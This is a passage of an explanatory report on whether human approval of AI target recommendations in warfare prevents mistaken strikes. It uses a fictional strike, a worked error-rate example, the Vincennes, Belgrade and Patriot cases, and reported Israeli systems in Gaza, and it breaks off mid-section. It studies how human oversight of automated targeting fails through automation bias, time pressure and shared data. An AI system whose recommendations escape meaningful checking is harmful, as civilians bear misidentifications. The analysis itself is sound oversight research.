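# Does Human Review of AI-Generated Target Recommendations Change Strike Outcomes?

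## How a machine's target recommendation is approved, and what a check can change

Targeting is the military term for choosing what to attack and which weapon to use. Staff officers long did this work by hand, from aerial photographs, intercepted messages and informants' reports. Over roughly the past decade, several armed forces have moved part of it to software that sifts phone records, satellite images and drone video and proposes people, buildings or vehicles to strike. Such a program is a decision-support system, which proposes or ranks targets for people to decide on but does not itself fire. A recommendation is a target the system proposes, together with the data shown to support it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note reports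 that Israel has used such systems in Gaza and that belligerents have used them in the Russia–Ukraine war. The United States has the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds.

Armed forces that use AI to recommend targets tend to give the assurance that a human approves every strike. This reviewer may be an intelligence analyst, a military lawyer or a commander. Human review is the step between recommendation and strike at which the reviewer can stop the strike. It is hard to tell whether this step changes what gets hit, because no public dataset compares the same strikes with and without review. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from past wars, experiments with soldiers and cadets, and fields like mammography where someone later counts the reviewer's mistakes.

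### One strike, from a phone signal to the damage report

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, follows a fictional strike from the beginning. Airwars says advanced militaries already use the technology in the story.

An army is watching a town across the border, from which enemy forces have launched attacks. Software compares satellite images and flags changes, and in a month it has marked twelve sites as potential targets. Unmarked trucks come and go at one of them, a disused community centre. The army now logs every phone that enters the site. One phone enters and sends a text message, which software intercepts and translates. The translation contains the words "launching soon". Telecoms records match the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo.

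A scoring program has already given every resident a number from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to belong to the enemy army. It classes everyone at seven or above as a member, and Christo has a seven. The evidence for his score is mixed. Two of his Facebook posts may endorse the enemy army, but two Telegram posts lean against it. About 30% of his Facebook connections are enemy soldiers, he has phoned members of that army six times in two weeks, and street cameras have placed him near one of its bases three times.

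The analyst then has three minutes to check the score, because the threat counts as imminent. The original text message is on the screen, but it is in a dialect the analyst does not speak, and the duty translator is unavailable. The analyst reads only some of the evidence and confirms the score. Command signs off quickly and sends a drone. The drone's software labels four people loading crates as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and the analyst urges a strike before the trucks leave.

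On paper, a large air force requires several more steps between that moment and a strike. The process in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* starts with target development, in which planners work out what the target does for the enemy and what attacking it would achieve. In vetting, specialists from the national intelligence agencies then verify the intelligence and analysis behind the target. Validation determines whether the target still matters and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war, and staff are supposed to repeat it until the strike happens or they drop the target. The target then goes on a list, either of targets open to attack or of targets that need special permission. A no-strike list covers protected sites that must not be attacked, such as schools and hospitals, so someone at this stage should check whether the community centre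 is really disused.

Military lawyers, called judge advocates in the US, review the target against the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when force is allowed. Other specialists estimate civilian harm by a standard five-step method, using software that predicts what a given weapon would do to the surroundings. Their work can change a strike without cancelling it. If a target is near a school, its file may forbid the closest aim points or allow only certain weapons there. The commander then approves all or part of the ranked list, with the lawyers serving only as advisers. Planners in the unit that flies the mission are supposed to check the coordinates again.

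After a strike, the Air Force carries out an assessment to find out whether the attack had the desired effect, whether it met the objective and what to do next. These are mostly questions about the enemy. An army could see the trucks burning and the site out of use, answer all three questions, and never learn that Christo was a civilian. This is one reason it is so difficult to say how often reviewers get things wrong.

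All of this describes deliberate targeting, where there is time to plan. Dynamic targeting is for targets found too late to include in the plan, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides this faster process into find, fix, track, target and engage. Christo is on this faster path, where a target can be checked only in the time before it drives away.

Software is also used after the initial recommendation. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the tools in the Maven Smart System help to fuse intelligence, identify and track people and objects, compare courses of action, match weapons to targets, estimate collateral damage and assess the results. So when one program has recommended a target, the lawyer reviewing it may be reading a civilian-harm estimate produced by another. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue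 in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, based on reported Israeli use, that such systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that calling them mere aids to human decisions understates their role.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department's 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). The 2023 revision kept this definition (Human Rights Watch, 2023). There is no agreed international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US definition may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that a chain of software running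 from detection to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, the practical difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system is how a mistake does harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nothing happens until a person both believes the output and acts on it. The whole safety argument for decision support depends on that extra step, but the step can be small. The American Patriot air-defence battery uses the same hardware in its manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target, and its automatic mode, in which the battery engages by itself.

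If the reviewer approves every recommendation, a decision-support system is still decision support in law and on the organisation chart, but the targets hit are the same ones an autonomous weapon with the same software would have hit, only a little later. In practice, a decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in how often the reviewer rejects a recommendation and whether those rejections are correct.

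### How reviewers go wrong

A reviewer can trust the machine too much or too little. Too much trust is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission).

If Christo's analyst also had drone footage of him teaching children all afternoon and confirmed the score anyway, that would be an error of commission. An error of omission could occur if a primary school had opened next to the community centre but nobody had entered it in the database. The damage-estimation program would show no warning, so the analyst would never look at the street. Omission is harder to notice afterwards because nobody overruled any evidence.

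Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a machine's correct advice or trusting it less than the same advice from a person. It can also harm people. If a reviewer distrusts a correct recommendation and lets a missile crew go, that crew can fire the next day. A high number of refusals does not by itself make a good reviewer, because a reviewer who refused every strike, including the correct ones, would also stop all the wrong ones.

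The useful measure is the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop), together with the share of correct recommendations they stop by mistake. Calculating either requires establishing afterwards which recommendations were wrong. In war, investigators rarely do this for targets that forces strike, and even more rarely for targets they reject, because there is no strike site to examine.

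### A thousand recommendations

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system produces 1,000 target recommendations, that 100 of them are wrong, and that every approval leads to a strike. Approving any of those 100 would cause a misidentification, meaning a strike on a person or object wrongly believed to be a military target.

Suppose a machine makes 1,000 target recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer who stops 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones rejects 60 wrong and 45 right. Of the 895 approved, 40 (4.5%) are wrong. A hurried reviewer who stops 10% of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones approves 990, of which 90 (9.1%) are wrong.

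| Review | Wrong ones stopped | Right ones stopped | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Hurried | 10 | 0 | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |
| Careful | 60 | 45 | 895 | 40 | 4.5% |

A reviewer who has plenty of time but sees only the data that misled the machine does worse than a hurried one. If the phone records place Christo at the wrong address, reading them slowly and carefully will not reveal the error. Such a reviewer stops almost none of the wrong recommendations, so the results are close to the top row of the table.

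Public debate tends to confuse different comparisons. Comparing the machine plus review with the machine alone measures what the approval step adds. Here, review reduces wrong strikes from 100 to 40 if it is careful, or to 90 if it is hurried. Comparing careful review with hurried review measures what an army gains by slowing the check while keeping the same software, which here is 50 fewer wrong strikes.

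The comparison most civilians would care about is between the software with human review and people working alone, but the table doesn't show how people did before the software arrived. If the same staff working by hand would have found 100 targets and got 8 of them wrong, the software with careful review would have reduced the error rate from 8% to 4.5% but increased the number of wrong strikes from 8 to 40.

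Critics and officials often talk past each other because they are making different comparisons. A critic asks whether people in the target area were safer before the army bought the system, and an official replies that a human approves every strike. The official is comparing the machine with review to the machine alone, so the reply could be true without answering the critic's question. Conversely, a rise in civilian deaths after a system arrives does not show that reviewers catch nothing, since the number of strikes may have risen at the same time.

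Volume deserves its own calculation. The expected number of wrong strikes is

N × e × (1 − c)

where N is the number of recommendations, e the share of them that are wrong and c the catch rate. With 1,000 recommendations and the careful reviewer, this gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40. With only 100 recommendations and the same reviewer it gives 4. Even with no review at all, 100 recommendations would produce 10 wrong strikes, a quarter of what the careful reviewer lets through at the higher volume. To get back down to 4 at 1,000 recommendations, the army would need a catch rate of 96%, or a machine that is wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%.

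A defender of the software can fairly object that most of the extra 900 targets are real, and that hitting them may shorten the war or protect the army's own soldiers. The defender may be right, and this could justify the additional harm, but it doesn't show that review prevented that harm.

### What a check needs in order to work

The example already includes the most important condition, independent information, which is evidence about a target that does not come from the data behind the recommendation. Reviewers can get it from a drone that watches the house for two days, an informant, or a translator who speaks the dialect, but not from looking at the same score again.

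This also affects how reassuring a long chain of approvals should be. Suppose three successive reviewers each have a catch rate of 60%. If each has separate evidence, then of 100 wrong recommendations, 40 get past the first reviewer, 16 past the second and about 6 past the third. If all three read the same file, the errors that survive the first reading are probably the ones that nobody could spot from that file, and close to 40 get through all three. Military organisations have practical reasons to share files. The Air Force recommends that the staff who pick targets and the staff who direct surveillance work from the same databases, because this can save time in sending a drone or satellite to look. But one outdated entry can then reach everybody.

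Time is the condition people argue about most, especially since the reports of twenty-second checks in Gaza. The time available for each check depends partly on staffing. At three minutes each, as in the Airwars story, 1,000 recommendations take 50 hours of analysts' work. At half an hour each, they take 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock to finish in a day. An army can manage this by hiring reviewers or making fewer strikes. It can also cut each review to three minutes, which requires no extra reviewers or reduction in strikes that day.

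Reviewers also need the authority to reject a target. Under the American procedure, the lawyer's objection is advice, so it stops a strike only if the commander accepts it. An analyst's doubt has even less formal weight, unless the rules require a target to be confirmed before it goes further. An organisation chart may show five people reviewing a target when only one of them can reject it.

Superiors must also not penalize reviewers for refusing recommendations. The careful reviewer in the example stopped 105 recommendations, of which 45 were good targets. That record looks poor to a commander, because more than four in ten refusals were mistakes, and each mistake may have let an enemy fighter live. The commander doesn't see the 60 wrong strikes that the reviewer prevented. The hurried reviewer, meanwhile, never blocked a good target. If superiors promote people for targets struck, or hold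 reviewers responsible for a target that escaped, they will teach careful reviewers to hurry, even if they never order them to.

Marijan gives much the same list from a policy perspective in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* She asks for training, time, authority and institutional support so that commanders and operators can evaluate recommendations instead of just approving them. Training matters because a reviewer who does not know how a system tends to fail will not know what to check in the three minutes.

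### Do people really check?

Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, a US Army information operations officer writing in a personal capacity, makes the military's case in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). The article discusses Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Fecteau says people are mistaken to think that officers approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. In his account, the software sorts and ranks, analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams conduct reviews, and commanders make the final decision and answer for it. He argues that speed matters because the older process was too slow in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi crews fired their mobile Scud missiles and drove off before American forces could strike them.

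Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* reports proponents' view that the technology could reduce human error and limit civilian harm, but also cites reports from Gaza that faster targeting encourages reliance on unverified output. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the benefit is supposed to come from software sorting the raw material, which frees analysts for harder judgments. This seems right, but the benefit depends on how the commander uses the time saved, which could go to checking each target more thoroughly or to processing more targets.

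The critics expect the number of targets to rise. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns of attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions impossible, and argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Marijan fears that judgment will become a procedure. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft goes further and contends that the approving officer verifies nothing, because a neural network produces a score without reasoning that anyone could inspect.

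That last claim is too strong. An officer who has another source of information can find out that Christo is a teacher without reconstructing how the program selected him. The objection does hold when the officer has only the score and its supporting data, which will happen more often as the tempo increases.

The two camps also disagree less than they appear to. Fecteau himself worries that recommendations carry an "aura of probabilistic certainty", and that reviewers increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it. Blanchard and Bruun describe the same risk when they write of the human as a passive approver. Hardly anyone in this debate denies that a person signs off. The two camps disagree about what that person does before signing, and there is little public information about that.

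RUSI cites claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, and *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites media reports that the Maven Smart System was key to that pace. The strike count doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a given target. A single reviewer would have had less than a minute and a half for each, but reviewers work in parallel, and much of the list may have been vetted long before the war, since the Air Force describes target development as a year-round activity. Early vetting carries a different risk, that the information may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. RUSI judges that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear.

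Neither Fecteau nor Marijan reports how many recommendations reviewers refuse. Armed forces could publish that number without identifying any targets. It would let an outsider distinguish the careful reviewer in the example, who refuses about one recommendation in ten, from the hurried one, who refuses one in a hundred. It would not be a catch rate, because some refusals are mistakes.

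## Human approval before today's AI: Vincennes, Belgrade and the Patriot batteries

Armed forces do not publish how often reviewers reject a target, but after some of their worst mistakes they have published what the people approving the attack could see and what they did with that information. In each of three American cases that predate the current software, at least one person could have stopped the attack but did not. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

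These cases cannot show how often human approval prevents mistaken strikes, because nobody opens an inquiry when a mistake is prevented. They do show how approval failed, and Belgrade provides a baseline for human target selection without AI.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The Iranian air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board. Fogarty (1988) reconstructed those minutes for the US military in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, using the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

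The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers and display consoles. When an operator selects an aircraft, the console shows its range, course, speed and altitude, along with the code sent by its transponder, a radio device that answers electronic queries. Mode II codes are military. Mode III is the civilian mode, though military aircraft can send it too. The captain, Rogers, sat in front of large screens that showed aircraft and ships as symbols on a map. Operators could type labels onto the symbols, but these screens could not show altitude in real time.

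For the whole flight, Aegis tracked an aircraft that climbed steadily and sent only a Mode III code, but the crew came to believe that an F-14 was diving at them.

The misidentification began about three minutes after the airliner took off, when the sailor supervising identification announced a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He was using a separate device that picked up replies from one patch of sky at a time and had to be moved by hand. Fogarty found that the sailor had left it on Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The code could have come from a military plane parked at the airport, since the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. Another sailor queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but this changed nobody's mind, and an operator labeled its symbol "F-14" on the large screen.

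Later, when the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the sailor who relayed tactical information began calling out that it was descending, although it was at roughly 11,000 feet and still climbing. Fogarty never fully explained this. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a story unconsciously bends new data to fit it. Fogarty also suggested that the sailor may have read out the falling range and his listeners taken it for altitude, or that he may have swapped the two himself. One supervisor firmly remembered seeing 7,800 feet. The aircraft did pass through that height as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

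These reports reached Rogers through the officer who advised him on air defence. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that a quick look at the console directly in front of this officer would have shown the altitude rising. The officer testified that he had no reason to doubt sailors he knew to be reliable. Crist sent him a letter of censure, which the Secretary of Defense ordered withdrawn. Three other crew members backed the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently, since they were all listening to the same excited voices on the same internal circuits.

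Rogers did not read the altitude himself. He normally left the read-outs to operators, who he said were better trained to use them, and he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Crist put the time for the final decision at a minute or less.

Some of the crew's expectations were reasonable. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. In the preceding month, American ships had radioed 150 challenges to approaching aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners. But those figures covered only the aircraft that ships chose to challenge, and more than 1,700 commercial flights passed through Omani air traffic control in a single week that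 July.

The identification of the aircraft as an F-14 met some resistance. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Rogers also held his fire at 20 miles, the distance at which he had told his superior he would shoot, because the ship had picked up no radar emissions from the aircraft. This gave him more time, but it helped little. The crew kept radioing warnings, some addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and the Airbus pilot, busy with take-off and air traffic control, was probably not monitoring the civilian distress frequency.

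Rogers's superior, the admiral commanding the task force, had agreed to the engagement provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He was formally a second reviewer, but he had no usable live data link to the Vincennes and relied entirely on the ship's own description of the target.

About 18 miles away, the crew of the frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft. Two sailors recalled identifying it as a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular Iran Air service, although the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides, who had a similar radar picture in the same few minutes, correctly judged the aircraft no threat. The comparison with the Vincennes is imperfect because gunboats were not attacking the Sides and the plane was not heading for it, which was part of the captain's reasoning.

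### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's CSET, says that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off. The military's own report supports the claim about climbing, but not the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

Crowe wrote in his endorsement that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one by radar. A sailor gave the Airbus its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy". The Mode III code fitted an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft had also sent civilian codes and flown civilian routes. Even the automatic identification that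 Kahn and colleagues describe in their comparison of Aegis and Patriot sorts aircraft into categories such as friend, unknown and hostile, rather than by type.

Nobody in the inquiry's account distrusted Aegis, although Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a bias against the automation. It would have been a clear example of algorithm aversion if Aegis had labelled the aircraft an airliner and the crew had fired anyway. Instead, the system held correct measurements, and in the last minute nobody with influence over the decision compared them with what people were shouting. The crew even trusted a machine's read-out for the false F-14 code. A Los Angeles Times report from the time, *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, described the error more accurately when it said the crew had misinterpreted the system's data.

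The senior officers disagreed about whether correct altitude information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought that if Rogers had used only the data in the system, he might not have fired. Crist called the final report of a dive possibly pivotal. Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have settled the matter, since an attacker at 13,000 feet could still have struck the ship, and without the F-14 label the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile". He wrote that Rogers had every right to suspect the aircraft until someone proved otherwise, and that "the proof never came".

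Crowe is probably right that a correct altitude would not have proved the aircraft harmless. If so, the crew's misreading was only part of the problem. When the rule is to assume that an unknown aircraft is hostile, a reviewer with accurate but inconclusive data will still approve the shot. Better displays would help only if they made the reviewer sure enough to overcome that assumption.

The crew's version also reached the public first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially described a plane diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. The investigation found that the plane was climbing, flying more slowly and inside the corridor. If Aegis had not recorded its data, the inquiry would have relied much more on people who sincerely remembered a dive.

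To stop the launch, Rogers needed to know that the aircraft was climbing and, ideally, what it was. The crew could see the climb on the ship's consoles, including the one in front of his chief adviser on air defence. Fogarty considered a visual sighting the only sure way to tell an airliner from a hostile aircraft, and no American plane was in position to make one. The Vincennes crew therefore had enough information to seriously doubt that the aircraft was an F-14, but not enough to prove that it was an airliner.

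### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The people who put the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on a target list were not under fire and had weeks to check their work. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999), the CIA director's testimony to the House intelligence committee, describes errors by people using maps, photographs and databases, with no AI involved.

In March 1999 the American command was looking for more targets, and the CIA began to consider the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that supported the Yugoslav military. The CIA knew the street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but an air strike needs precise coordinates. In April officers consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American government map from 1997. None of them showed the headquarters.

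An intelligence officer therefore estimated the position by intersection and resection, which the military teaches for working out an unknown location on land from known ones. These methods give only an approximate position, so they are unsuitable for aiming a bomb in a city. The building the officer settled on, about 300 metres from the real headquarters, was the Chinese embassy.

Several more checks followed, and none caught the mistake. The CIA held three meetings on the target, but nobody explained or questioned how the officer had found the building. Tenet said the mistake "took on the mantle of fact". The file didn't warn that the location was uncertain, so reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, testified alongside Tenet that the review that should have happened in Washington did not. At the same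 time, a target package that looked finished was arriving from the field, and people took it at face value.

Reviewers compared the coordinates with a database, but the database entry came from an analyst who had been working on the same target. They were therefore comparing the location with itself, a process Tenet called circular. The comparison could have caught a typing error but not the selection of the wrong building.

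The no-strike list failed because the databases behind it were out of date. Hamre said that staff compared the list with the coming days' strike plans every day, and embassies were plainly off limits. But every database that included the Chinese embassy had it at its old address, some four miles away, even though it had moved in 1996. Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so places that nobody intended to attack got little attention. Satellite images did not help either, because they showed no flags or seals on the building. An outdated database also figures in the 2026 strike on a school at Minab.

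Reviewers did take care to limit harm to civilians. They noticed an athletic facility near the building they had misidentified, and this was one reason the attack took place at midnight, when nobody would be using the facility. Hamre said that the approval stage covered whether a target was legitimate and how to limit the damage around it, but did not normally include asking whether the coordinates were right.

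One intelligence officer doubted the location. Targeting was not his job, and he had come across the proposal by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that put the procurement headquarters a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples responsible for the target and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support him, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not yet know that the building was on the strike list.

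He found out when he returned on Friday afternoon, with the attack due that night. He could not reach the same officer in Naples, so he told another there about his concern and learned that the aircraft was already on its way. People in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same directorate. Nobody took the problem to a senior manager who might have stopped the attack. The New York Times reported that the CIA's inspector general found the analyst's concerns had gone unheeded. Tenet told the committee that he was still examining individual responsibility, and reprimands followed.

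Even this officer suspected only that the building was the wrong one, not that it was an embassy. That would have been sufficient grounds to stop the strike, since a reviewer needs good reason to think a building is not the target and does not need to know what it is. But Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that stopping the bombing this way would not have vindicated the system. The doubt came from someone outside the review process who happened to have a good memory.

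This account comes mostly from the institutions that made the mistake. Many Chinese officials did not accept it, according to the New York Times. Porter Goss, the House committee's chairman, said that it had interviewed the doubting officer and the people he called, and that the evidence so far pointed to simple miscommunication. Tenet and Hamre both said that nobody involved knew the building was an embassy. Their account is plausible partly because it reflects so badly on both their organisations.

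Reviewers would have stopped this strike if they had known the embassy's current address or the true location of the headquarters. American officials had visited the embassy, staff at both the CIA and the Defense Department knew where it was, and a 1997 intelligence report contained the correct address. But nobody entered the address in the databases or consulted any of those people about the target. Hamre said that target files for buildings in cities would in future have to state how analysts had found the location and how confident they were. Tenet wanted people who had seen a place in person to help confirm its location, which would give reviewers the independent information they lacked in 1999.

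### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Kahn and colleagues count three friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. In the other two, coalition aircraft were misclassified, which led to the loss of the Tornado and the F/A-18 and the deaths of three people.

A Patriot crew can choose how much to automate. In the manual setting, an operator uses each radar track's location, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions to decide whether it is a friend or an enemy. In the automatic identification setting, the software decides this using the same kinds of data. In the semi-automatic engagement setting, the software also picks out and ranks the threats, but a person has to give the order to fire. In the fully automatic setting, the battery fires on anything that meets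 its criteria unless a person halts it.

Army guidance from 2002 made Patriot's fully automatic setting the default, on the grounds that a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. The argument is good for ballistic missiles but weaker where friendly aircraft share the sky, because firing at the wrong target is then a serious risk, as well as firing late. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board blamed a series of human and machine failures and found the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software badly suited to the mission.

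Critics also faulted the crews' training, which emphasised rote drills over judgment. The Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and not question the system, so their automation bias was a product of their training. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave them another reason to trust it.

In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semi-automatic rather than fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track. Of the older cases, these are the closest to a reviewer approving a recommendation from a modern decision-support system. The approval made no difference in those engagements, because the battery would presumably have fired at the same aircraft without it. A researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew "de facto a fully automated system".

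That is too broad a verdict on Patriot crews, because the same operators may have rejected other false tracks during the war. But when they approved one, more time would not have helped much if all they could check was the software's own radar track and transponder reply.

To stop these engagements, an operator needed to know that the track was a coalition aircraft. Others in the coalition knew this, including the aircrews and whoever had sent them on their missions, but the information either did not reach the person confirming the shot or did not persuade them in the time available. Similarly, the information needed to stop the Belgrade strike had existed within the American government beforehand.

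### The Army's practice and the Navy's

Aegis and Patriot both track aircraft and missiles, and both can identify a threat and either leave the firing to a person or fire on their own. Kahn and colleagues use them to show that two services can run similar machines in opposite ways. They argue that the Army built its routine around trusting the system and the Navy around its crew.

On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is set to automatic. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the transponder equipment may be faulty and recommends having as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that doesn't reply. If time is short and no correct reply comes, it advises assuming the contact is an enemy.

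The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shot down the Airbus, so it cannot show how that crew had learned to think. It does show that people can be taught to distrust a machine and still be quick to fire. It advises suspicion of the equipment but, when time is short, resolves any remaining doubt against the aircraft. The Navy's scepticism would therefore do little to protect an airliner with a faulty transponder.

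Adding people does not necessarily add checks either. Rogers had rearranged his crew for the Gulf so that his best air-defence officer sat beside him and an inexperienced officer filled that man's usual post. Crist thought this in effect removed a double check on the information from the consoles. The officer beside Rogers was also handling radio reports to the task force commander, and Fogarty concluded that this made it harder for him to assess the aircraft for himself. Humans were more involved on the Vincennes than in a Patriot battery on its automatic setting, but much of their involvement consisted of repeating one another.

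Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is fail-safe, and the evidence supports little more than that. The incidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats. Nobody can tell from these cases whether the Army's habits or the Navy's produce fewer wrong shots without knowing how many engagements each service's crews correctly refused.

### How common were such mistakes?

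Hamre told the Belgrade hearing that the whole Kosovo campaign had involved more than 9,300 strike sorties, over 900 targets attacked and about 30 cases of unintended damage, which he also described as cases of unintended deaths. Those cases equal about 0.3% of sorties, or roughly 3% of targets. Hamre also said that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9% of those hit, which would fit one wrong location, the embassy, among some 900 targets. Goss was not much reassured, and replied that he would worry more about flying if someone told him that 49 of his next 50 flights would land safely.

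None of these percentages is a misidentification rate for the campaign, because Hamre's 30 cases mix bombs that missed, pilots under fire who mistook what they saw, and a planned attack on the wrong building. They also include only cases the Pentagon knew about when he testified, weeks after the bombing ended. Comparing Kosovo with a later campaign that used AI would require separating those causes and counting them the same way in both.

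The embassy bombing was also unusually easy to discover as a mistake, because a government was certain to protest. Jim Gibbons, a Republican on the committee, said that Congress would probably not have held a hearing on the faulty databases if the embassy had not been hit. If the officer had mistakenly located the target at an ordinary office building, the strike might have been recorded as a success even though the bombs hit the wrong place.

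## Gaza: Lavender, the Gospel and the twenty-second check

The analysts who got the location of the Yugoslav headquarters in Belgrade wrong had weeks to check one building. In Gaza, the Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. That is more than 400 a day, compared with between 100 and 125 a day in its 2014 war there. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, reports these counts and attributes part of the increase to software that proposes targets.

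Most public information about how officers checked those targets comes from anonymous soldiers who spoke to one journalist, Yuval Abraham. He wrote that investigation and a second one, in April 2024, about a system called Lavender, and he co-directed the 2026 documentary *NAZA*. The army disputes much of what his sources told him.

### What the three systems did

*Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war* (Meyer, 2024) summarises how the sources said Lavender worked. The system learned the typical traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, from photos, phone data, communication patterns and social media connections. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they matched those traits. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

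The training data also included some civil defence workers. If engineers labelled them as militants, the system would have learned to treat rescue workers' habits as suspicious.

The international law scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In their interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rehak says that the system used positive-unlabeled learning. This method trains a program on confirmed examples of one group, here known militants, and on a mass of people whose status is unknown. It suits an army that can identify some militants but cannot confirm that everyone else is a civilian. It also makes errors hard to measure, because without a set of confirmed civilians, nobody can directly count how many the program wrongly marks. Someone has to investigate a sample of the marked people by other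 means.

Someone also has to choose the score at which a person becomes a potential target. Lowering this threshold gives reviewers more names to check, and the added names have weaker evidence behind them. Abraham's sources alleged that Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, loosened the search settings in the first weeks of the war. Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, argues that where people did intervene in this process, they seem to have widened the definition of a target instead of questioning it.

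The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommended buildings as targets. *Expedient or Reckless*, an April 2024 analysis by the war crimes researcher Elliott, suggests that the program probably recommended a place when satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly linked a militant to it. That place would often be his family's home.

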